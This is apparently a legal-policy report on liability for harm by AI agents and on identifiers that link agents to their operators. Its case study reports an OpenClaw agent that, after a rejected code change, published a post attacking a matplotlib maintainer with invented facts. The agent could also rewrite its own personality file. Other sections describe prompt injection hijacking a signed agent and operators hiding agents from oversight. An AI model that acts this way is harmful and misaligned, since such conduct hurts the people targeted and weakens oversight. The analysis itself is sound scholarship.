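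Under the analogy, the exception for employees on a frolic would also seldom free the operator from liability because, as *Governing AI Agents* points out, AI agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty.

Courts have not yet treated software itself as a legal agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2024 case in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers using them. The alleged agent was the company that sold the software, so the case doesn't establish that software can be anyone's agent.

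### Strict liability for dangerous systems

Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes holding those who train and deploy the most advanced AI systems strictly liable, as American law does with people who use explosives. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so a developer could take every recognised precaution and still expose the public to a large risk. Courts in negligence cases tend to examine the precautions and overlook the decision to build or release the system. Weil would also allow extra damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, because no company could pay for the catastrophe itself.

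The argument is persuasive for the systems Weil has in mind, but few agents in shared spaces would meet the legal test for an abnormally dangerous activity. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. An agent that buys stock for a shop fails both requirements. Courts could reserve the category for agents with unusually dangerous abilities, which would leave the rival without compensation.

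Some people also worry that full liability would make agents less useful. *The Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that operators who had to pay for all the harm their agents caused would tightly control them and limit what they could do. That caution is desirable when the harm an agent does to strangers exceeds what it earns. It is more harmful when the agent also benefits people who pay nothing for it. For those cases, Herbosch suggests spreading some of the cost through insurance or public subsidies.

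### The party best placed to prevent the harm

Kolt would divide liability among the companies and people around the agent according to how well each could have prevented the harm and can repair it. A court would consider who had seen the safety tests, who could change the agent's design or settings, and who had the money to pay. In the shop case, the developer would probably pay most of the damages if it alone could limit the number of offers. If the software had a limit that the owner switched off, the owner would pay most of the damages.

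This proposal is weakest where it makes a company pay because it can afford to. That is hard to reconcile with recent English decisions on employers' liability, and it would give companies a reason to run agents through subsidiaries with few assets. It would be better to use insurance to cover harm by operators who can't pay damages, and to divide fault according to who could have prevented the harm.

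Smakman and colleagues would shift liability from operator to developer as AI agents become more autonomous. They would extend the approach of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, to answer for how an approved vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends defining a similar responsible entity for robots and other physical AI systems.

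The comparison with cars is imperfect. The 2024 Act deals mainly with approval and criminal offences. Compensation depends on an earlier statute, under which the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Agents are also assembled differently. One company presents a finished car for approval, while an operator can combine one company's model with another's agent software and then add tools and instructions. Legislators could make whoever sells an agent for unsupervised use the responsible entity, and treat operators who assemble their own agents as developers. Without such a rule, the victim would have to work out who built each part.

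Yao reaches a similar result through existing American doctrines. An operator who sets only a goal resembles the client of an independent contractor, and an agent that abandons the goal altogether resembles an employee on a frolic. In both cases Yao would hold the developer mainly liable, because it let the agent act freely without requiring it to get approval before risky steps.

But the contractor exception makes sense partly because the victim can sue the contractor, a separate business with its own money. An AI agent has no money, so Yao has to put the developer in the contractor's place, although the operator may never have hired the developer. Under Yao's approach, an operator who knowingly gives an agent blanket authority can still be partly at fault.

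### If liability follows control

Oliver points out that if liability depends on control, operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate."

On the marketplace figures, the incentive not to check an agent's plans could be $3 per task. If a court treated an owner who checks as being in control, and therefore liable for any flood, but excused an owner who never looks, the owner who checks would lose 50 cents per task on average, as under strict liability. The owner who never looks would keep the task's full value of $2.50. Yao's contractor analogy carries some of the same risk of rewarding inattention, because a one-line instruction leaves the operator with less control than a detailed one.

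American employment law already contains a partial answer, because courts consider whether the employer had the right to control the work, even if the employer never used that right. A shop owner who could have stopped the agent at any time had that right even while asleep. Operators could try to avoid liability by choosing agents that they cannot easily stop or inspect. Kolt's approach has the same weakness if a court looks only at what the operator could do when the harm occurred.

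Control is a sensible reason for imposing liability, provided that operators can't end their liability by giving up control. Courts can prevent this by looking back to when the operator launched the agent and considering the limits and approval steps it could reasonably have chosen, including those that came with a different product. Herbosch's emphasis on the decision to deploy leads to this approach. Yao would similarly treat a switch to autonomous mode as a recorded choice that can increase the operator's share of the fault.

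### If liability follows foreseeability

If operators had to pay only for harm from the particular acts they could foresee, the least predictable agents would be the cheapest to run. Operators would also have a reason not to test their agents, since testing could make more harmful acts foreseeable.

Herbosch and some of the Singapore group argue that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. The standard covers what a reasonable operator ought to know, so refusing to run an affordable test does not excuse an operator's ignorance.

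His answer depends on the assumption that current systems are what he calls "weak" AI, limited to specific tasks whose dangers are easy to identify. He concedes that more autonomous systems could cause kinds of harm that nobody expected. Many agents already fit his description badly, because the same agent may write code, send email and spend money. *Governing AI Agents* questions whether a foreseeability requirement suits agents while their behaviour is so unpredictable and so few people can see how they work.

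*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that, given the published incidents, operators ought to know that agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. A break-in by an AI personal assistant would once have seemed far-fetched, but each report of one makes it harder to call unforeseeable. Operators should easily foresee a flood of offers from an agent told to get the best price with no limit on how often it could bid.

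The earliest victims of each new kind of harm may still go uncompensated, as often happens to the first person bitten by a seemingly gentle dog. Only strict liability would reliably protect them. Several people can often foresee the same harm. Yao accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care, but it cannot determine how to divide the fault between operator and developer.

### Dividing a loss among several defendants

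Suppose a court finds the developer careless for not limiting the number of offers, the shop owner for skipping the check, and the rival for not capping its own agent's spending. It assigns them 50%, 30% and 20% of the fault. The rival's 20% share reduces its damages from $5,000 to $4,000.

How much the victim collects depends on whether the defendants are jointly and severally liable or only severally liable. Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand the full award from any defendant, who may then recover the others' shares from them. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. American states differ on which rule applies.

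| Rule | If the developer can pay | If the developer cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | The developer ends up paying $2,500 and the owner $1,500 | The owner pays $4,000 |
| Several liability | The developer pays $2,500 and the owner $1,500 | The owner pays $1,500, and the rival loses the other $2,500 |

Joint liability suits strangers better, because they did not choose the developer and may be unable to find it. The shop owner chose the developer and could have picked one with insurance.

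An operator's carelessness does not necessarily relieve the developer of liability. Tesla tried to use a driver's negligence as a defence after a crash involving a partly self-driving car. Herbosch doubts that this defence will often succeed, because American law can hold someone liable for carelessly enabling another person's carelessness. He adds that accepting it would encourage developers to design agents that emphasise users' mistakes instead of preventing harm.

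If the marketplace supplied the buying agent, it would have the duties that Ayres and Balkin give to hosts. If it only let other people's agents in, the rival would need to show that the marketplace had a duty to limit their traffic. The rival's contract with the marketplace may also restrict any claim.

Fault is harder to divide when agents create or provoke other agents. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool.

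Mukherjee and Chang would treat the software as a source of evidence about the human choices behind the harm, not as a defendant. The goals it pursued are evidence of intention, its predictions are evidence of foresight, and its safeguards are evidence of care. A graph then connects the people, companies and AI systems that contributed, so that a court can trace the harm to developers, companies that adapted the model, operators and users.

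In the shop case, the court would ask who told the agent to keep bidding until the price fell, whether there was any sign that the agent had predicted the rival's costs, and who could have set a limit. These questions would help a judge organise the facts, but they would not determine the percentages.

The method depends on records that the likely defendants usually hold. Yao would have courts draw conclusions against a developer or operator who controlled the logs and failed to keep them, or even require that party to disprove fault. This rule is sensible for claims by strangers, who have no other way to learn what happened inside the agent.

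*Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads among owners, users and designers and is hard to attribute clearly. The rival's agent answered every offer, and its answers may have prompted more of them. If several shops' agents joined in, a computing bill would be easy to divide. An owner whose agent sent 60% of the offers could pay $3,000 of a $5,000 bill. Liability for a crashed server would be much harder to divide, since no single agent's messages need have been enough to crash it. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that no legal regime yet apportions fault along a whole chain of this kind.

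The next table applies each theory to the original bill. It assumes that the court accepts the $5,000 as a loss the law can compensate, that all the defendants can pay, and that the rival was not careless.

| Theory | Who pays the $5,000 | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic personhood | The agent's fund, with the rival bearing any shortfall | A new law, and how much money the agent has |
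| The agent as a tool | The shop owner | Whether sending the same offers by hand would have been a wrong |
| Negligent deployment (Herbosch) | The shop owner, or the rival if the owner took reasonable care | A duty of care, and a careless choice of agent or careless supervision |
| Objective standards (Ayres and Balkin) | The shop owner, the developer or both | Which of them failed to take the care its role required |
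| The agent as an employee (Lior, Diamantis) | The shop owner, however carefully they supervised | Whether a human buyer would have committed a tort by sending the offers |
| Abnormally dangerous activity (Weil) | Probably the rival | A buying agent is unlikely to count as abnormally dangerous |
| Ability to prevent and repair harm (Kolt) | Mostly whichever of the developer and owner could more easily have limited the offers | Access to test results, control of the settings, and resources |
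| Liability that rises with autonomy (Smakman and colleagues) | Mostly the developer | How far the agent acted without supervision |
| Contractor and frolic analogies (Yao) | Mostly the developer, with a share for an owner who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority | What the logs show about instructions, permissions and approvals |
| Operational agency (Mukherjee and Chang) | The developer and the owner, in shares | Whose choices the agent's goals, predictions and safeguards reflect |

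## Identifiers that link an agent to its operator, 2024 to 2026

Whichever theory of liability a court adopts, the rival seller can collect the $5,000 only after finding out whose agent sent the offers. That is often hard in a shared space, because an operator can open a marketplace account in a few minutes and abandon it after the first complaint. An internet address may lead only to a cloud company that rents the same address to many customers. Since 2024, researchers and network companies have proposed identifiers that would accompany an agent's messages and lead back to someone responsible.

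### Acts that nobody claims

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI tells the householder that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, the companies' systems all report that they stayed within the householder's instructions, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

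The investigators find the householder easily, because the traffic came from that home. But they can't tell which company's software made the decision, so a court would struggle to divide the loss between the householder and the developers. In a marketplace, the victim may not be able to identify even the householder. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identity for the link that is missing in that case, between an AI system's act and a human.

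Tracing can change what operators do even if it sometimes fails. In the earlier marketplace example, a task carried $5 of expected harm if the owner skipped a $2 check. If victims can trace a proportion *p* of harmful agents, an owner who skips the check expects to pay $5 × *p*. Under a negligence rule, an owner who checks owes nothing, so checking is cheaper once *p* exceeds 40%. Under strict liability, the owner stops running the task once *p* exceeds 50%. An identifier that some operators evade could therefore make the others more careful, although the evaders may well run the most harmful agents.

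### What an agent identifier contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. A label that named only the model would be of little use, because millions of people may run agents on it. Two instances of the same model can also behave differently, because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one.

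The proposed ID has two parts. One is a unique string of characters, which could combine a code for the system with a code for the instance. The other is a set of attributes, or links to them:

- the system's documentation and test results;
- earlier incidents involving the system or the instance;
- the instructions and stored memory that the instance is working from;
- the instances that created it, and any that it has created.

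An aircraft's tail number works in a similar way, because it identifies one aircraft and leads to that aircraft's maintenance history.

In the basic version, the company that hosts the AI system, such as OpenAI, issues the ID. Chan and colleagues call this company the deployer, a term that does not refer to the customer who gives the agent its task. Websites and other agents would receive the ID when they dealt with the instance, while auditors and regulators could obtain it from records. Fewer people would have access to some of the information. For example, if an ID included the user's name, perhaps only government authorities should see it.

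Records can outlast the agent, which partly solves the problem of copies that vanish. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues' paper, a user's agent creates several more agents at different hosting companies and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time here, since the police could also trace internet addresses. A user could break the links by copying text from one instance into another by hand.

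Identifiers can also help stop harm while it is happening. If an agent floods discussion forums with messages, each forum can block it, but the agent can move on to the next one. If several forums report the same ID to the company hosting the agent, the company can find the agent and shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares these IDs to the numbers an operating system gives running programs, which let a user stop one program without turning off the computer. According to the paper, existing access tokens could help attribute an incident, but an internet address may not reliably identify one agent.

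### Delegation credentials

An ID issued by the hosting company may show which agent acted without showing what its operator allowed it to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a credential that could show a website both. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols that people already use to log in to one site with an account from another or to let a calendar program read their flight bookings.

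The proposal uses three tokens, which are pieces of digitally signed data. An ID token represents the user, as in an ordinary login. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its known limitations. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and authorises the agent to act. It can also include limits on what the agent may do, an expiry date for the permission, and an address for logging the agent's actions.

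South and colleagues propose limiting agents mainly by restricting the resources they can use, such as files, websites and payment accounts. Ordinary software can enforce a read-only rule on a folder, but an instruction to avoid "sensitive data" depends on how the AI model interprets "sensitive", and an attacker may be able to manipulate the model into ignoring the instruction. An AI model could translate the user's plain-language instructions into precise rules for the user to approve, but users who receive too many such requests may approve them without reading them.

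### One signed offer

Suppose the shop owner runs the buying agent on the shop's server. The owner logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent and signs a delegation token. The token allows the agent to buy stock on this marketplace until Friday evening, spend up to $1,000 and make up to 20 offers an hour.

The agent also needs a way to sign its messages. Meunier and Major (2026) describe the main protocol for this, Web Bot Auth, in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The owner creates two linked keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on the shop's web domain. The agent signs its messages with the private key. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to make new ones.

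When the agent sends an offer, it includes in the request the signature, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the web address that leads to the public key. Web Bot Auth has no delegation rules of its own, but an agent can sign additional fields, so the shop's agent could include the delegation token and sign that too.

The marketplace fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the marketplace can treat the key's web address as the agent's identifier and record it, limit the agent's traffic or block the agent. It can also read the delegation token and refuse the twenty-first offer in an hour. That would prevent most of the flood, which would help the rival more than a good legal claim afterwards.

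If the marketplace checks signatures but ignores the limits, the flood of offers still reaches the rival. The rival can then obtain the marketplace's log, perhaps by court order, and trace every offer to the same address on the shop's domain, which is strong evidence of whose agent caused the bill. The token also shows that the owner considered 20 offers an hour enough. If the owner had set no limit, they would have to explain why.

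The protocol's minimum requirements don't make the log good evidence of what the agent offered. A signature only has to cover the marketplace's domain, so someone who copied a signed request could attach its signature to a different offer until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum lifetime of 24 hours. The marketplace should require signatures on offers to also cover a digest, a short code computed from the message's contents. It should also keep the public key, because operators remove old keys from their sites when they replace them.

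### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed the covered parts of a message. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

| Question | Does a valid signature answer it? | Where the answer might be |
|---|---|---|
| Which key signed the message? | Yes | The signature and the public key |
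| Which website published that key? | Yes, if the site that received the message fetched the key or has reliable proof of its source | The key's web address |
| What did the message contain? | Only if the signature covered the contents | A signed digest, with the saved message |
| Which person or business was the operator? | No | The hosting company's accounts, or the domain's owner |
| Did the operator authorise the act? | No | The delegation token and the operator's instructions |
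| Had someone manipulated the agent? | No | The agent's own logs and the pages it had read |

An operator is hardest to identify when a large company hosts its agent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Amazon's agent-hosting service, Bedrock AgentCore, signs its browser traffic with a key for the whole service, though Amazon plans to give customers their own keys. If the shop owner used such a service, the rival's evidence would lead to Amazon, and the rival would need Amazon's records to find the shop.

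Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, explains in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that websites face the same problem, because their servers see the intermediary and not the user. It now offers a partial remedy called a Hashed User ID. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the ID lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A site could block the shop owner's account without blocking every customer of the same service. The ID alone does not give the rival the account holder's name, but the rival could quote it when asking the hosting company for that name.

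A signature does not prove that an AI agent took part, because an ordinary script can use the same key. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) propose testing for an agent by asking questions about a long written passage, which language models can answer and simple scripts cannot. The test was 96.5% accurate overall across eight language models and two scripts. It could help a site keep out junk sent by simple scripts. It would rarely matter to a damages claim, because an operator who floods a site using a script is, if anything, easier to blame than one who uses an agent.

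A more important problem is manipulation through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. The agent may follow those instructions and sign the resulting requests with its real key. The signatures would be valid, and the log would link the requests to an operator who never asked for them. A spending limit would still cap some of the damage. Whether the operator was careless would depend partly on how well known the attack was and what access the agent had.

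Delegation limits can also help an operator in court. South and colleagues discuss apparent authority, the rule that a human agent who reasonably appears to have permission can bind a principal. A seller who has read a $1,000 limit can hardly claim to have believed the agent could spend $10,000. But the limit should not defeat a claim by someone the agent injures. Employers remain liable when employees break rules while doing their work, and an unenforced written limit may be evidence of poor supervision.

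### Adoption and the standards work

Cloudflare published the Web Bot Auth proposal in May 2025 and began using it that July. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) chartered a working group in October. *web-bot-auth*, a technical guide, gives the group's original deadlines as the end of April 2026 for finished specifications and the end of August for advice on using them. The group adopted the main draft only on 1 September 2026. The draft may still change, and it expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces or approves it.

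Companies already sign and check agents' requests, though the standard is not final. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests and that Google's agent signs some of its own. Google calls its system experimental and advises websites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. Akamai, another large network company, checks them for its customers, who decide whether to admit, delay or block the sender. Visa and Mastercard have built on the same signing method for payments by agents.

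These names show that the protocol works at scale, but there seems to be no published figure for the share of agent requests that carry a signature. Meunier and Major write that most web requests have no signature. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) puts automated traffic at more than half of all traffic to sites on its network, with AI agent traffic growing fastest.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project on agent identity. NIST took comments until 2 April on questions that included how to identify agents and how to keep records that an operator cannot later disown (NIST, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards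 for Agent Identity*.

NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises those comments and still lists a draft project plan as future work. The project aims to produce practical guidance for organisations that use agents. This would not give injured third parties a right to learn an operator's name, but good guidance could influence what courts expect of a careful business.

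### Privacy and anonymous speech

An identifier that helps a victim find an agent's operator can also help others find the operator. Someone who uses an agent to publish criticism of an employer or a government may have good reason to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activity could reveal its user even without a name. Hackers could steal the hosting company's list of users, or a government could demand it. Businesses could rank people by their agents' records and unfairly refuse service to some of them.

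South and colleagues' proposal adds a further risk, because an identity provider that handles every login can see which sites a person's agents use. They suggest giving the agent a different pseudonym for each site. Another option is a credential that proves one fact, such as the user's permission to spend $1,000, without revealing anything else. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, June 2026) describes a related project, PACT, in which Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are designing a way to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users.

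These methods protect privacy but can leave a victim with no one to sue, because a site that knows only that a visitor is legitimate can't disclose the operator's name. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual and suggest using role or company names instead. That is sensible for a news company's crawler, but a victim may be unable to identify a hobbyist from a name such as "example-crawler-v1".

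A reasonable compromise is a public pseudonym, with a hosting company keeping the operator's name and disclosing it only under a court order. This would not fully protect a dissident from a hostile government, so sites should not require identifiers for every kind of activity. Chan and colleagues would focus IDs on large payments and services that contact people, and let agents without IDs use other services. Agents that publish are a harder case, because anonymity protects whistleblowers but also protects the operator whose agent attacked a software maintainer in February 2026.

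### Stolen and borrowed credentials

Anyone who steals an agent's private key can sign messages that appear to come from its operator. NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that people often leave agents' credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many people also share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard for a site to tell the agent from its user. According to NIST, this is especially hard with consumers' agents, because the businesses they visit have little control over how people set them up.

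Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the public key from its site, but other sites may keep using saved copies until they next refresh them. If a site keeps copies for a day, the thief can keep using the key there for up to a day after its removal. Short-lived signatures do not help much, because the thief can use the private key to make new ones.

A website's mistake can also implicate an innocent operator. Suppose the site has saved the public key of an attacker, who then sends a request that names a shop's web address. If the site looks up the key without checking which address published it, it will attribute the request to the shop. The shop could not detect or prevent this, because the site would never contact it. The draft therefore requires sites to check the key and the address together.

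For these reasons, Chan and colleagues argue that an ID should not be the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation. A court could treat a valid signature as good initial evidence and let the operator show that someone stole the key, since the operator knows far more than the victim about how it stored the key. Even if the operator proves the theft, it might have been careless, for example by leaving the key in an open file.

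### Agents that carry no identifier

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run an agent without a hosting company. That agent will have an ID only if its operator chooses to get one. Web Bot Auth was designed for honest operators who want websites to recognise their agents. It is not meant to identify agents whose operators choose not to use it, and an operator with a bad reputation can move to a new web address.

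Honest operators may also hesitate to identify their agents. Amazon complained that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and a company that expects websites to block its agent has a reason not to announce it. Some sites also show agents different content than they show people. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a study of that practice, found content written only for agents to be rare, but it still calls voluntary labels a liability until agents can prove what they are.

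Sites can encourage identification by giving signed agents faster service or access to more functions. Chan and colleagues suggest slowing financial transactions that come without an ID. They also point to Let's Encrypt, a service that automated the certificates behind secure websites, as a model for giving IDs to people who run their own agents. Such incentives work on a shop that needs the marketplace, but they are weaker against someone who wants to do harm and whose agent can pass for a human visitor.

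When an agent has no identifier, investigators can look for a fingerprint, a pattern in its traffic or behaviour that distinguishes it from other agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a system that combines several layers of such evidence to attribute web agents. Xu and Li used four classifiers to distinguish people, scripts and agents by their behaviour on shopping sites, with an average accuracy of 95.8%. Their study had only 12 human participants and three agent set-ups, so the figure may not hold on the open web. A fingerprint is also more likely to identify a type of software than the person running it, so it could help confirm a suspicion but would be weak evidence on its own.

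### Who decides which agents get in

Web Bot Auth could give a few network companies considerable power over agents. Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots programme on 1 July 2025, the same day it began testing a system for charging AI crawlers. Crawlbase, which sells web-scraping services and so benefits from open access, argues that the timing was deliberate and that the web is dividing into signed and unsigned lanes. Rijo also links signatures to charging, since a site can't charge a crawler without knowing whose it is. Montti (2026) similarly describes PACT as gatekeeping in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*.

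The protocol lets an operator publish a key on its own domain, and any site can check it without a prior agreement or Cloudflare's help. A companion proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would give operators a common format for describing their agents. But many sites rely on a network company to check their traffic, and Cloudflare requires operators to register their keys before it counts their agents as verified. A small operator that Cloudflare rejects could lose access to many sites at once and have little chance to appeal.

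Competition between network companies would reduce this danger, and so would published admission rules and a right to have a refusal reviewed. Sites can also record an agent's identity without requiring a network company's approval to admit it. A marketplace that admitted every agent but kept signed logs would be more useful to the rival seller than one that admitted only approved agents and kept no records.

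## The agent that attacked a software maintainer, February 2026

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun sent the project a change meant to speed up some code. After Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. The agent had no identifier linking it to its operator, who came forward six days later but stayed anonymous.

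In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts on the case, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib accepted new code only if a human could show they understood it. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to write the code.

In its post, the agent called the rejection prejudice and claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It mixed invented facts with his record of contributions and personal details from the web. The agent linked to the post in a comment on its rejected request, according to Willison (2026). The agent later published an apology but kept sending changes to other projects.

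About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is only his impression, but it suggests that the post did some harm to his reputation. Courts have long compensated reputational harm, so he would not have faced the rival seller's difficulty in recovering purely financial loss.

### How the operator ran the agent

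The operator called the project a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. On the operator's instructions, it scheduled its own tasks, which included looking for mentions of itself, finding projects, submitting changes and answering comments. The operator also told it to blog frequently about its work and its interactions on GitHub, the code-hosting site, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The operator was therefore monitoring the agent through a public website, and would see a bad post only after it was published.

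The operator supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". This is the most damaging fact in the operator's own account, because the agent was giving the operator a chance to step in and was told to stop asking.

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not stand down when it was right. The file's "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. The agent could edit the file, as it could with OpenClaw's default version. The operator did not know when the line about standing down had been added or changed.

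Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training. It also contained no instruction to attack anyone, which makes the operator a little less to blame. But an operator who lets an agent rewrite its own instructions has good reason to reread them.

The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The isolated machine kept the operator's personal data from leaking, but little in the set-up protected the people the agent wrote about.

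### Whether anyone directed the attack

Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the post without its operator's direction or approval. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an agent wrote it.

His evidence that the agent acted autonomously starts with its activity on GitHub, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. The agent researched and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession, faster than a person could have by hand. The posts were typical of AI in style, whereas the operator's later statement was more rambling and had spelling mistakes. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll.

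Within the 75%, Shambaugh considers two ways the personality file could have become combative. The operator may have written it that way, as phrases like "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest, or the agent may have changed it over time, perhaps after reading posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He suspects a mixture of the two.

The operator may have directed the attack. They could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and they waited six days to come forward and then offered only what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading on a popular technology forum. If that was the operator, the coin would have been a motive to stage the attack, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists more likely created it. For the remaining 5%, he notes that this kind of attack had not happened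 before, and he cites a study estimating that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from humans posing as bots.

No one could check the operator's account of events because the operator was anonymous, the only activity logs came from GitHub, and the personality file could have been fabricated. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded from the information then available that no one could know whether the agent had acted autonomously.

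The activity record is good evidence against the theory that one person was posing as the agent, since few people work for 59 hours without a break. It is much weaker evidence that the operator gave no instructions, because a short private message would leave no trace on GitHub. Shambaugh also treats the post staying up after the apology as a sign that no operator was present. But the operator admits to answering the agent's reports of criticism, so the operator's absence is a poor explanation for why the post stayed up.

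Shambaugh argues that the answer matters less than people think, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. He is right about the danger to future victims, but in a lawsuit the answer could determine what the operator did wrong.

| What happened | Shambaugh's odds | The operator's likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | Carelessness in setting it up, in not reviewing its posts or in leaving the attack online |
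| The operator directed or approved the post | 20% | Deliberate publication, perhaps knowing that parts were false |
| A person posed as an agent | 5% | The same as for any anonymous author |

### Fault in defamation

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that states may not hold a publisher liable for defaming a private person unless the publisher was at fault, at least on matters of public concern. Most states require the claimant to prove that the publisher was careless about the truth, so Shambaugh would have had to prove that the operator was careless.

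The maintainer would have had a reasonable case against the operator, who told an agent to write publicly about its dealings with other people, used models well known to invent facts, and arranged for the posts to go out unread. The operator could reply that nobody had seen an agent do this before and that the personality file forbade nastiness. But false statements about named people are an ordinary risk of publishing unread AI text, even if a personal vendetta is a surprising cause.

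If a court classed Shambaugh as a public figure in the debate over AI and open-source software, he would instead have to prove that the operator knew the post was false or was reckless about its truth. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), recklessness means that the publisher had serious doubts about the truth, and an operator who never read the post could hardly have doubted it. By Shambaugh's own estimate, there is only a one-in-four chance that any human wrote, directed or approved the attack, well short of "more likely than not". A rule meant to protect honest critics would thus give operators a reason not to check what their agents post, unless courts adopted something like Ayres and Balkin's objective standard.

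Shambaugh was probably a private figure, since a defendant cannot make someone a public figure merely by attacking them. The content of the post would have been a bigger obstacle to a defamation claim, because much of it guessed at his motives, and American law does not allow damages for opinions that no one could prove false. A judge could well treat "It's insecurity, plain and simple" as an opinion. The invented details are a better basis for a claim, but only if they made people think worse of him.

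A claimant in an English defamation case does not have to prove that the defendant was careless about the truth. Since the Defamation Act 2013, however, the claimant must show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Shambaugh's quick and widely read reply may have prevented such harm.

### The duty to stop and correct

The operator's position worsened once the complaints arrived. The agent reported the criticism, and the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The agent kept running until six days after the attack, and Shambaugh noted that the operator never explained why.

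American courts have long had a rule for people who fail to remove someone else's defamatory words from their property. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone wrote on a tavern's toilet wall that a woman was unchaste and added her telephone number. Her husband called and asked the bartender to remove the message, but it was still there later that evening. The California Court of Appeal held that a jury could find the tavern's owners had adopted the message by knowingly leaving it up after a reasonable chance to remove it.

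Under this rule, an operator cannot avoid liability simply by arguing that the agent published the post. The operator controlled the blog, as their later statement on it showed, and so resembles the tavern owner from the moment they knew what the post contained. Shambaugh would still have to prove that they knew. The agent's report of negative feedback gave the operator strong reason to read the post, but does not prove that they did.

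If a court instead treated the operator as the original publisher, leaving the post up would matter less to liability. Under the single-publication rule that most American states follow, an unchanged web page does not create a new claim each day it stays online. Leaving the post up could still increase the harm, and a prompt correction would usually have reduced the damages.

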